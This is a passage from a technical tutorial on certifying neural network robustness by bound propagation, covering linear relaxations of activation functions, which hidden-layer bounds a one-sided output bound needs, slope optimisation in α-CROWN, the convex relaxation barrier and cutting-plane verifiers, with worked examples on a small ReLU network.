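At e = 1 this is the chord, and at e = −1 it is the parallel line λz, which is the lower line with α = λ. The same symbol e appears in the expression for every later neuron that uses this ReLU, so the terms in e can cancel even though the computation runs forwards. The final expression gives both bounds, which are its centre minus and plus its total radius.

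Singh, Gehr and colleagues built the verifier DeepZ on this idea in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it reached 97% verification accuracy at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

### Parallel lines and separate lines

Parallel lines also simplify the backward pass. If each neuron's upper and lower lines have the same slope, the choice between them affects only the constants, so the output's lower and upper bounds share every coefficient. Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses this to compute both bounds from a single chain of matrix products.

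On the running network, with the same pre-activation bounds as before, parallel lines give

- output ≥ −(395/56)x1 + (347/56)x2 − 35.875
- output ≤ −(395/56)x1 + (347/56)x2 + 17.679

The resulting bounds are about −56.18 and 50.38, which are looser than the interval bounds on both sides. A zonotope with these pre-activation bounds gives the same two numbers. The bounds are loose because the lower line for p2 drops to about −6.4 at p2 = −10, where the ReLU is 0. Sharing the coefficients can therefore give looser bounds than intervals, although this example is unfavourable and parallel lines can do much better than intervals elsewhere.

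Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived the same computation from linear programming duality. Replacing each ReLU with the triangle around it turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a sound lower bound on the original minimum. Here the dual has the form of a network run backwards, with a free parameter α between 0 and 1 at each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l), which makes the backward pass linear. Weng and colleagues note that with this choice the two methods compute identical layer-wise bounds.

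CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. It computes the upper and lower bounds with separate recursions, as in the worked example. Fast-Lin is the special case in which the two coefficient matrices are equal. DeepPoly has the same two-line structure as CROWN, and both methods choose whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 gives the smaller area between the lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places all these methods in one framework, in which they differ mainly in the lines they allow.

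Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit by the certified radius, the largest ε for which a method can prove that no perturbation within ε changes the label to a chosen wrong class. They found this radius by binary search, recomputing all the bounds for each ε. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified radius was 26% larger with CROWN (0.00169) than with Fast-Lin (0.00134). For a four-layer MNIST network, it was 21% larger (0.00997 with CROWN and 0.00823 with Fast-Lin).

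Neither figure measures how far the bounds are from the true values, because exact radii are infeasible to compute for networks of that size. Weng and colleagues made this comparison on a smaller MNIST network with two layers and 20 neurons per layer. The average radius certified by Fast-Lin was 0.0309, about 40% of the exact average of 0.0777 computed with Reluplex.

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers of its kind, and *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) extends it to networks that process speech.

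### Sigmoid-like activation functions

The backward pass never uses the fact that the activation function is a ReLU. It needs only one line above the function and one below it on the interval from l to u. Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, and Zhang and colleagues treat three cases:

- If the interval is entirely positive, the chord is the lower line and any tangent within the interval is an upper line.
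- If the interval is entirely negative, the chord is the upper line and any tangent is a lower line.
- If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches it at a point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the graph to the left of zero. A binary search finds the points of contact, and if one falls outside the interval, the chord takes that line's place.

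For tanh on the interval from 0 to 2, the chord is about 0.482z and the tangent at z = 1 is about 0.420z + 0.342. Unlike a ReLU, tanh is never exactly linear on an interval of positive width, so every tanh neuron adds some error.

Newer activation functions such as GELU and Swish, which are common in language models, do not fit these three cases. Kern and colleagues use a rule that covers them all. For an upper line, they fix a slope m and choose the smallest constant that keeps the line above f, which is the largest value of f(z) − mz on the interval. The smallest value of f(z) − mz gives the constant for a lower line. For a ReLU, the rule recovers the chord when the slope is u/(u − l), and the lower line αz when the slope is α, between 0 and 1. For sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives the few points at which the largest or smallest value can occur. For functions without such a formula, they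 first enclose f between two piecewise linear functions and apply the rule to those. Every slope gives a sound line, so a verifier can search for good slopes. In their experiments, doing so proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods.

### Bounds for the hidden neurons

Every line in these computations depends on the pre-activation bounds l and u, so these must be known for each hidden neuron before the backward pass from the output can begin. The worked example computed them by interval propagation. A backward pass can also compute them, by treating each hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network that ends there.

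For q1 in the running network, the pass starts from the weights 4 and −2:

- q1 ≥ 4 · 0 − 2((9/14)p2 + 45/7) = (27/7)x1 − (36/7)x2 − 90/7, with minimum −36
- q1 ≤ 4((7/12)p1 + 35/12) − 2 · 0 = (14/3)x1 + (7/3)x2 + 35/3, with maximum 28

These happen to equal the interval bounds. The lower bound on q2 stays at 0, and its upper bound falls from 32 to 24.29. Because q2 is stable with either upper bound, its lines do not change, and the output bounds stay at −42 and 24.29. In deeper networks the interval bounds are usually much looser, and the choice of bounds matters more.

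The method computes bounds layer by layer, because the bounds for one layer determine the lines that the next layer's passes use. The first hidden layer needs no lines, because its pre-activation values are already linear in the inputs. Wong and Kolter handle a whole layer at once by starting the pass from the identity matrix, in which each row picks out one neuron. They start from its negative to bound the other side. Li and colleagues call this recursive approach the simplest and tightest way to get pre-activation bounds. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of passes grows with the number of hidden neurons, and *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies it as DeepPoly's main bottleneck. Xu and colleagues therefore also offer hybrids that bound the hidden neurons with intervals or the forward mode and use the backward pass only for the output.

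## Which hidden-layer bounds a one-sided output bound needs

The two backward passes on the running network started from eight pre-activation bounds, a lower and an upper bound for each of the four hidden neurons, but neither pass used all eight. A pass uses a neuron's bounds only to draw a line above or below the neuron's activation function. The sign of the neuron's coefficient determines which line the pass uses, and therefore which bounds it needs.

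### What each line needs

The lower line of a ReLU needs no bounds on the input z, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every real z when α is between 0 and 1. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) uses the bounds l and u in its formula for the upper line but only α in its formula for the lower line.

The bounds l and u can still guide the choice of α, as they do in the area rule of Zhang and colleagues and the fixed choice of Wong and Kolter. But a bad α loosens the output bound without making it wrong, and a rule based on l and u may do worse than a fixed value. In the running network, the area rule sets α = 1 for p2 because its interval extends further above zero than below it, and the output's lower bound falls from −42 to −66.

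The chord needs both bounds because it lies above the ReLU between l and u but below it elsewhere. If z can fall outside that interval, the output bound may be wrong. Loose bounds are safe because widening the interval raises the chord throughout the original interval.

Some looser upper lines need only one bound. Zhang and colleagues allow any line through (l, 0) with a slope of at least u/(u − l). With slope 1, the line is z − l, which lies above the ReLU for every z ≥ l, whatever u is. The horizontal line at height u, which interval propagation uses implicitly, needs only u. These lines can make the output bound much looser. In the running network, replacing the chord of q1 with the horizontal line at 28 lowers the output's lower bound from −42 to −56, and replacing it with the line q1 + 36 lowers the bound to −114. For p1, however, the horizontal line at 7 still gives −42, because the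 minimum occurs at p1 = 7, where this line meets the chord.

A stable neuron needs only the bound that fixes its sign. Running the network on one input from the set shows which bound to try. At the centre of the box, q2 is 6, so it cannot be negative throughout, and only its lower bound could prove it stable. That bound is 0, which is just enough, so we don't need to compute the upper bound. At the same point, q1 is −4, so only its upper bound could prove it stable. That bound is 28, which leaves q1 unstable.

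### The sign rule for hidden bounds

The pass for a lower bound uses the upper line only for neurons with negative coefficients, because, as *Certified but Private* (2026) notes in its account of CROWN, multiplying by a negative number flips an inequality. Combined with the needs of each line, this sign rule gives the following conditions for a lower bound on the output:

| Coefficient | State of the ReLU | Line | Bounds needed |
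|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Any | αz | None |
| Negative | Unstable | Chord | l and u |
| Negative | Stable, always on | z | l, to show that l ≥ 0 |
| Negative | Stable, always off | 0 | u, to show that u ≤ 0 |
| Zero | Any | None | None |

For an upper bound on the output, "positive" and "negative" change places.

Wong and Kolter's dual problem has the same structure. For an unstable neuron, the slope u/(u − l) multiplies only the part of the coefficient with one sign, and the free parameter α multiplies the part with the other sign.

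A program must know the sign of a coefficient before it can use the table to skip a bound. In the last hidden layer, the coefficients are the output weights, so their signs are known from the start. In earlier layers, they depend on the slopes of the lines used in later layers, and hence on the bounds for those layers. In the running network, if s is the slope of q1's chord, the coefficient of ReLU(p1) in the lower-bound pass is 2 − 8s. With s = 7/16, this is −1.5, so the pass uses the chord of p1. If s were below 1/4, the coefficient would be positive and the pass would need no bounds for p1.

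A program could compute hidden-layer bounds on demand, as the backward pass reaches each layer, but existing tools tend to compute them in advance. Luna, described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), first runs interval propagation through the whole network to find the unstable neurons, then tightens the hidden bounds with backward passes.

### The count on the running network

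With α = 0 for unstable neurons, the two passes from the output use these bounds:

| Neuron | Coefficient, lower pass | Bounds used | Coefficient, upper pass | Bounds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(q1) | −2 | l and u | −2 | None |
| ReLU(q2) | 1 | l | 1 | l |
| ReLU(p1) | −1.5 | l and u | 2 | l and u |
| ReLU(p2) | 2.75 | None | 1 | l and u |
| Total | | 5 of 8 | | 5 of 8 |

The upper pass needs the lower bound of q2 to establish that q2 is a valid upper line for ReLU(q2). The lower pass uses it only to choose α = 1 for this neuron instead of the default of 0, since ReLU(q2) ≥ q2 is always true. With α = 0, the output's lower bound would be −56. Four numbers are therefore enough for the lower pass if the program chooses α = 1 for q2 without this bound.

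These totals leave out the bounds needed to compute other bounds. First-layer bounds come directly from the box, but second-layer bounds depend on first-layer ones. The lower pass needs both bounds of q1 = 4 ReLU(p1) − 2 ReLU(p2). A backward pass for the upper bound of q1 uses the chord of p1, and one for its lower bound uses the chord of p2. The output's lower bound therefore depends on both bounds of p2, which brings the total to seven numbers, every hidden-layer bound except the upper bound of q2.

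The output's upper bound still needs only five hidden-layer bounds. It uses no bounds of q1, and the lower bound of q2 = 2 ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2) needs no computation because a ReLU is never negative. The output's upper and lower bounds therefore need different hidden-layer bounds, even for the same network and input set.

### How one side at the output becomes two inside

The step from five numbers to seven is typical. Suppose a hidden neuron h needs both bounds, and an unstable neuron g in the previous layer feeds it with a nonzero weight. The pass for the lower bound of h starts with this weight as the coefficient of g. The pass for the upper bound can be run as a lower bound on −h, so it starts with the negated weight. One of the two coefficients is negative, and that pass uses the chord of g, which requires both bounds of g. The same argument then applies to the neurons that feed g.

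Even one unstable neuron with a negative output weight therefore makes both bounds necessary for every unstable neuron that feeds it, and for every unstable neuron that feeds those. In a fully connected network, these are usually all the unstable neurons before the last hidden layer. Interval propagation also needs both bounds for a neuron when paths of opposite sign connect it to the output.

α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes α. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it using only a function that returns lower bounds. The method calls this function twice for each hidden neuron but only once for the output.

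Bounding several outputs removes most of the savings that remain in the last hidden layer. In a classifier with ten classes, a neuron's coefficients in the nine margins are all positive only if its weight for the correct class is the largest of the ten. If the weights are independent draws from one distribution, the chance of this is 1 in 10, so about a tenth of the unstable neurons in that layer need no bounds, compared with about half for a single margin.

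Kern and colleagues pose verification as finding an upper bound on the largest violation. In an appendix, they state the usual rule that the last layer needs only this upper bound, while all other layers need both bounds. The rule accurately describes their algorithm, which prepares two lines for every neuron and has to work for any activation function, but it slightly overstates what a ReLU network requires. The upper bound on the running network needs no bounds for q1 and only one for q2. Such exceptions are few in a deep network with mixed signs, so the rule is a good approximation there.

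The bound propagation library auto_LiRPA follows the same rule. In its documentation, *API Usage*, the function for computing bounds has separate switches for the lower and upper bounds of the output, both on by default. It offers no such choice for hidden layers, and users who supply precomputed bounds must give them as pairs.

### How accurate the hidden bounds must be

Verifiers often compute hidden bounds less carefully than the output bound, because hidden bounds are numerous and affect the result only through the lines. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, report that hidden neurons usually get rough estimates. They prefer a tighter method for the output's lower bound, because its sign decides whether a case is proved. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, allow a looser relaxation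 in the hidden layers for a similar reason, since each neuron there requires two optimisation problems instead of one. In their experiments, they compute hidden bounds by both interval propagation and the method of Wong and Kolter, and keep the tighter result.

However, rough estimates can loosen the output bound, and the two sides may matter to different degrees. The upper bound on q1 is 28, but its exact maximum is 22. Using 22 would raise the output's lower bound from −42 to about −34.55 and prove that the output stays above −40. The lower bound of −36 on q1 is exact, but any value between −84 and −36 would give the same output bound of −42.

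This happens because the pass subtracts a multiple of q1's chord, so the minimum tends to occur where q1 is large. Here the relaxed problem reaches its minimum at ReLU(p1) = 7 and ReLU(p2) = 0, where q1 is 28 and the chord has height 28 whatever l is. The pass still needs some lower bound on q1, because without one the only safe choice is the horizontal line, which gives −56. In larger networks, many neurons depend on the same inputs and the minimum need not lie at any one neuron's upper bound, so this asymmetry will often be weaker.

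### When no hidden bounds are needed

If every coefficient in the lower-bound pass is non-negative, the pass uses only lower lines and needs no hidden-layer bounds. It can then go straight from the output to the inputs, using only the input box.

One way to guarantee this is to make every weight after the first layer non-negative. The first layer's weights may have any sign, because no activation function comes before them. In the running network, q2 = 2 ReLU(p1) + ReLU(p2) has this form. The lower lines with α = 0 give q2 ≥ 0, which happens to be the exact minimum. With α = 1 for both neurons, the bound is 2p1 + p2 = x1 + 6x2, whose minimum on the box is −8. Both bounds are sound, and neither uses the ranges of p1 and p2. ReLU networks with such weights are convex functions of their inputs, and a later section covers them.

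The upper bound on the same expression needs all four hidden-layer bounds, because both coefficients are positive and so both neurons use their chords. Non-negative weights therefore make the lower bound easy to compute but do not reduce the work needed for the upper bound.

Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for a lower output bound to use only lower lines, because the sign of each neuron's coefficient determines which line is used. Suppose a neuron feeds one later neuron with weight 2 and another with weight −1, and both later neurons have coefficient 1 after their lines are applied. The earlier neuron's coefficient is then 2 − 1 = 1, so the bound uses its lower line despite the negative weight.

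If all the output weights are non-negative, setting α = 0 throughout the last hidden layer shows that the output is never below its bias, without using any hidden bounds. This takes no computation, but the result is the same for every input set and is usually too weak to prove anything. With negative output weights, the same step gives an upper bound. The running network's upper pass uses this step for one neuron when it replaces −2 ReLU(q1) with 0.

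### Other activation functions

ReLU is convex, so it has a lower line that needs no bounds. For other functions, the rule Kern and colleagues use to choose a line's constant provides a test for such a line. If f(z) − mz has a minimum over all real numbers, and not only on the interval from l to u, then the line with slope m and that minimum as its constant lies below f everywhere and needs neither l nor u. Similarly, if f(z) − mz has a maximum over all real numbers, using it as the constant gives an upper line that needs neither bound.

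| Activation | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | αz, no bounds | Chord, l and u |
| Exponential | Any tangent, no bounds | Chord, l and u |
| Square root | Chord, l and u | Any tangent, no bounds |
| GELU, Swish | z/2, no bounds | Shifted line, l and u |
| Tanh, sigmoid | At least u, both for the tightest line | At least l, both for the tightest line |

The exponential is convex, so each of its tangents lies below it everywhere. The square root is concave, so its tangents lie above it. GELU and Swish are not convex, but they resemble the ReLU closely enough that each has a line that never rises above it. For Swish, z/2 is such a line, because Swish is z times the sigmoid of z, and subtracting z/2 leaves (z/2) · tanh(z/2), which is never negative. The method of Kern and colleagues still computes both the lower and upper lines from the interval, which makes them tighter.

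No sloped line bounds tanh or the sigmoid everywhere, because both functions level off in both directions and any sloped line eventually crosses them. The only lines that are valid without bounds on the neuron's input are horizontal, at −1 and 1 for tanh, and these do not vary with the input. A useful line therefore needs at least one bound on the input, whatever the sign of the coefficient.

The tangent lines that Zhang and colleagues use when the interval contains zero are nearly one-sided. For tanh with l = −1, the upper line is about 0.816z + 0.055 and touches the curve near z = 0.46. It lies above tanh for every z ≥ −1, so it is sound even if u is unknown. If u is below 0.46, the chord is tighter, but checking this requires u. The lower line is the mirror image and starts from u.

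Non-negative weights therefore help less in a tanh network than in a ReLU network. The output's lower bound would use only lower lines, which need an upper bound on each neuron's input. Computing those upper bounds in the second hidden layer takes upper lines in the first, and these need lower bounds. Networks with two or more hidden layers therefore need both lower and upper bounds. Tanh neurons are never stable, so the exceptions for stable neurons don't apply.

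### A loss that needs one line but two bounds

An example from training shows that needing only one line is not the same as needing only one bound. For a classifier with margins m₁, m₂ and so on over the other classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Robust training needs an upper bound on this loss over the input set. The logarithm is increasing, so an upper bound on the sum inside it is enough. Loss fusion, which makes the loss part of the network, bounds this sum with a backward pass. Every exponential has coefficient 1, so the pass uses only the upper line of the exponential.

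But this upper line is a chord between the two ends of the interval, so the method needs both a lower and an upper bound on every margin, even though proving the classification safe requires only the lower bounds. Adding the loss makes the margins hidden values, so the sign rule applies to them as it does to any other hidden layer.

As with the ReLU, a horizontal line doesn't need the upper bound, because the largest value of e^(−m) depends only on the lower bound of the margin m. Using this line for every class gives the ordinary loss evaluated at the margins' lower bounds. This bound is looser than the chord's. For example, if a margin lies between 1 and 3, then at a margin of 2 the exponential is 0.135, the chord has height 0.209, and the horizontal line has height 0.368.

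## Tightening the bound by optimisation

The lower line αz of an unstable ReLU is sound for every slope α between 0 and 1, and the worked examples so far mostly set α to 0. Optimising the slopes for the bound being computed makes it tighter. On the running network, this raises the output's lower bound from −42 to about −40.69, or to −36.75 if the slopes used to compute the hidden bounds are optimised too. Tightening the bound further requires a different kind of relaxation.

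### Slopes as adjustable parameters

The pass for the output's lower bound uses the chords of q1 and p1, and q2 is stable, so the only free slope is the one at p2. With that slope left open, the pass ends as follows:

- Weights of the second layer: output ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5
- Lines for p1 and p2: output ≥ −0.875p1 + 2.75αp2 − 35.875
- Weights of the first layer: −(1.75 + 8.25α)x1 + (11α − 0.875)x2 − 35.875

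The coefficient of x1 is always negative, so the minimum is at x1 = 2. The coefficient of x2 changes sign at α = 7/88, or about 0.08. Below that value, the minimum is at x2 = 3 and the bound is −42 + 16.5α. Above it, the minimum is at x2 = −1 and the bound is −38.5 − 27.5α. The best slope is therefore 7/88, which gives a bound of −40.6875.

Real networks can have thousands of free slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which adjusts them all by gradient ascent. The program computes the bound and its derivative with respect to every slope, moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. In the running example, a step size of 0.004 takes α from 0 to 0.066 and gives a bound of −40.91. The next step overshoots to 0.132, where the bound is −42.13. Both bounds are sound, so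 the program can keep the better one and stop after any step.

The same idea works for other functions with a range of valid lines. For example, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that αz is a lower line for |z| for any α between −1 and 1.

The lower and upper bounds have different optimal slopes. In the running network, they share no free slope. The upper pass uses chords at p1 and p2, and its free slope is at q1, where the best value is 17/716, or about 0.024. This reduces the upper bound from 24.29 to 23.93. In a larger network, a neuron may use its lower line in both passes, but usually with different coefficients, so each bound needs its own search. Anyone who needs only a lower bound on the output can skip the search for the upper bound.

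### Optimising the hidden bounds as well

With the hidden bounds fixed, no choice of slopes gives a better bound than −40.69. This is also the minimum of the linear program that encloses each unstable ReLU in its full triangle, since the best slopes always attain that minimum. Improving the bound further requires tighter hidden bounds, and the important one here is the upper bound of 28 on q1.

The pass for this bound also has a free slope at p2, independent of the one in the output's pass. Call it α′:

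- q1 ≤ 4((7/12)p1 + 35/12) − 2α′p2 = (14/3 + 6α′)x1 + (7/3 − 8α′)x2 + 35/3

The maximum is 28 − 12α′ until α′ reaches 7/24, where it is 24.5, and it rises after that. With l = −36 and u = 24.5, the chord of q1 has slope 49/121, and the output's pass becomes

- output ≥ −(150/121)a + (317/121)b − 3528/121

With α = 0 this gives about −37.83, and with the best slope, now about 0.069, it gives −36.75. The bound finally proves that the output stays above −40. The two passes need separate slopes, because using 7/24 in both would give −42.58.

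A linear program cannot make this improvement in a single solve, because the bounds l and u determine the slope of the chord, and treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. Xu and colleagues point out that solving the linear program tightens only the final bound, while α-CROWN can tighten the hidden bounds at the same time. In an example plotted over 200 iterations, α-CROWN's bound starts well below the linear program's but soon rises above it. A new linear program built on the optimised hidden bounds then gives only a slightly tighter bound. They report that α-CROWN can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program, because it runs on graphics processors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also describes its bounds as competitive with those of linear programs.

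### Shifting-based relaxations for other activation functions

For a ReLU, only the slope of the lower line is free, because the chord is the best upper line. For curved functions such as GELU, both slopes are free. Keeping the lines sound as the slopes change was difficult for earlier general methods, which needed a new soundness proof for each slope. SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, avoids this by computing a sound constant for any slope.

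For activation functions without a formula for the constant, SLiR builds the enclosing piecewise linear functions once, before the search starts. It uses a known limit on how steep the activation function can be. Together with the function's values at a few points, this limit bounds how far the function can rise or fall between them, and the algorithm next evaluates the function where this bound is most extreme. The search then uses only the piecewise linear functions, which are quick to optimise over.

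SLiR restricts the search to a range of useful slopes for each neuron, because some sound slopes give looser bounds than others across the whole interval. For tanh on the interval from 0 to 2, the upper line 1.2z is sound, but it lies above the equally sound line z at every positive point. The useful upper slopes run from about 0.07 to 1, the slopes of the curve at 2 and 0. Without the restriction, the bounds became much worse after the first gradient step. The search tightens the hidden bounds l and u as well as the final bound, and the ranges depend on l and u, so SLiR recomputes the ranges at every step.

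The experiments included four-layer convolutional MNIST networks with ε = 8/255, each tested on 100 images. The table gives the number of images proved robust. The last column instead counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any method could prove robust.

| Activation | α-CROWN, optimised | SLiR, initial lines | SLiR, optimised | No counterexample found |
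|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 6 | 63 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 81 | 86 | 95 |

SLiR proved 86 images for LiSHT, which is z · tanh(z), 7.8 times the 11 that the best earlier method proved. Most of its advantage over α-CROWN comes from better initial lines. α-CROWN has hand-made lines for GELU but breaks functions such as Mish into simpler operations, which loosens the bounds. On the CIFAR-10 networks, optimisation added at most two images per activation, and SLiR proved none for LiSHT. For sigmoid and tanh, which already had good lines, SLiR proved 33 and 21 images, compared with 33 and 20 for α-CROWN, and took longer. Adding a new activation function to SLiR also takes little work. For the functions that both tools support, SLiR needs 154 lines of code and α-CROWN needs 1,340.

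### The dual view: a bound as a weighted sum

Each bound in this section is a weighted sum of simple inequalities. For −40.6875, the weights are:

- 2 for ReLU(q1) ≤ (7/16)q1 + 63/4
- 1.5 for a ≤ (7/12)p1 + 35/12
- 7/32 for b ≥ p2
- 81/32 for b ≥ 0
- 77/32 for x1 ≤ 2

Adding these up and substituting the network's weighted sums cancels every variable except the output, which leaves output ≥ −40.6875. The weights on the inequalities are the multipliers, or dual variables, of the linear program. The two lower bounds on b, b ≥ p2 and b ≥ 0, have a total weight of 2.75, of which b ≥ p2 gets 7/32. The slope α is the share that b ≥ p2 gets, which is 7/32 divided by 2.75, or 7/88.

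Any other non-negative multipliers that make the variables cancel also give a valid lower bound, though perhaps a worse one, so the search can stop at any time. If a solver works on the linear program directly, by moving between points that satisfy the constraints, and stops early, its current value lies above the relaxed minimum and possibly above the true minimum. That value is therefore not a sound lower bound.

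These multipliers prove nothing about the upper bound, which requires inequalities in the opposite direction, such as ReLU(q1) ≥ αq1 and the chord of p2, with their own multipliers. The two bounds come from separate optimisation problems that share only the network, the input set and any hidden-layer bounds used in both.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best multipliers attain the minimum of the relaxed problem exactly. They also prove that applying duality to the original problem, with the real activation functions in place of their relaxations, gives the same value as the tightest relaxation of each activation function on its own. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and many other functions. All such methods therefore have the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

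For a ReLU network, the barrier is the bound from a linear program that uses the full triangle relaxation at every unstable neuron and takes every hidden bound from similar linear programs. On the running network, this gives a lower bound of −36.75 and an upper bound of about 23.93. The optimised slopes reach both bounds, but the output's exact minimum and maximum are −33 and about 18.86.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the barrier for trained networks, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared it with the method of Wong and Kolter, which fixes the slopes by a rule. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some perturbation within ε. The share of images that a verifier cannot prove robust is an upper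 bound on robust error.

| Training | ε | True robust error | Limit at the barrier | Limit with fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The true values come from an exact solver that was given an hour per image and did not always finish. For the ordinary network, at least 12.9% of the images are robust, but no method limited by the barrier can prove it. The barrier matters much less for a network trained with such bounds.

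Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε at which they could prove robustness, on ten images from each data set. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, attacks succeeded only at values 1.5 to 5 times larger. Weak attacks may explain part of that gap. The researchers included a version that solved only the final linear program exactly and used hidden bounds that took less computation. Neither this version nor the full one came close to closing the gap.

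The bounds are loose because the neurons of a layer are treated as independent, because errors accumulate as each layer's bounds depend on earlier ones, and because each unstable neuron is relaxed. Branch and bound removes the relaxation of chosen neurons by splitting the problem into cases. The other methods that overcome the convex relaxation barrier relate several values in one constraint.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

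The triangle treats ReLU(p1) as a function of the single number p1. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues instead relax it as a function of all the inputs that enter p1, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020). This improves only the upper side, because the lower lines 0 and p1 are already the best possible. In the running network, one of the new upper bounds is

ReLU(p1) ≤ 0.75x1 + x2 + 2.5.

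ReLU(p1) is a convex function of the inputs, so it is enough to check the new upper bound at the four corners of the box. The bound equals ReLU(p1) at three corners, and at (−2, 3) the bound is 4 and ReLU(p1) is 0. The relaxed problem has its minimum at (2, 1.5), where the chord of p1 is 6.125 but the new bound is 5.5, the same as p1. The new bound lowers the upper bound on q1 to 22 and raises the output's lower bound to −33. Both are exact, though one can't expect this in a larger network.

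A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such bounds, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues find the tightest one at a given point in linear time. Their fast method runs an ordinary backward pass, finds the point where the relaxed problem reaches its optimum, and replaces any upper line that is too loose there. It then runs the pass again and keeps the better result. The method does this for each hidden neuron and for the output.

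One test measured how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each method could prove robust, leaving out images that the network misclassified. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly proved 160 images robust and the fast method 279. Linear programs with the triangle relaxation at every neuron, which reach the barrier, proved only 201 and took 50.5 seconds per image, compared with 8.7 for the fast method. Adding the new bounds to the linear programs raised the count to 429, at 136.7 seconds per image. The attack found no counterexample for 842 images, which left 413 neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

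Other methods constrain several neurons of a layer together. One of these, kPoly, verified 441 images on the same network, slightly more than the 429, but on a nine-layer network it verified 369, fewer than the 384.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that rules out some solutions of the relaxed problem but none that the real network can produce. Cuts are standard in mixed-integer programming, which handles linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network becomes such a problem if each unstable neuron has an indicator δ, equal to 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, with the constraints

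ReLU(z) ≤ uδ and ReLU(z) ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 recovers the chord. A cut can combine indicators and neuron values from any layers, so it can express dependencies that the triangles do not capture.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts to the backward pass. Each cut has a non-negative multiplier that changes the coefficients as the pass moves through the layers. Any choice of multipliers gives a sound lower bound, so gradient ascent can adjust them together with the slopes. Setting all the multipliers to zero gives the ordinary pass. The hidden bounds enter the formula as fixed numbers, so the cuts tighten only the final bound.

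The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver, which searches for them on CPUs while bound propagation runs on a GPU. Combined with branch and bound, GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 problems in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds per problem on each of the benchmark's three networks. On oval21 it verified 23 of 30 problems, compared with 11 for the best tools in the 2021 competition.

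The solver is too slow to find useful cuts for large networks. BICCOS, described by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, takes its cuts from branch and bound itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, which gives the cut

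δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

This cut differs slightly from an ordinary one because the inputs it excludes, those that make both neurons inactive, may well exist. It excludes them only because the property already holds for them. A positive bound computed with the cut still proves the property, but the bound may be higher than the network's true minimum.

The cut doesn't help in the rest of the same search if neuron 1 is already active in every remaining case. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to drop neurons from a proved case and check whether the proof still works, since a cut with fewer neurons rules out more. They also begin with several shallow searches that split on different neurons and share their cuts. On benchmarks with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, BICCOS verified modestly more problems than GCP-CROWN, with 125 compared to 119 on the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 compared to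 134 on the 2024 TinyImageNet benchmark.

### Affine-image propagation

All the bounds so far enclose the values entering a layer in a box. This is especially loose when the input set is a ball, meaning all inputs within a given Euclidean distance of a centre. The corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this looseness geometric loss and distinguishes it from functional loss, which arises when the linear bound is not the best one for the chosen set. α-CROWN has no functional loss on its boxes, but its geometric loss can be large.

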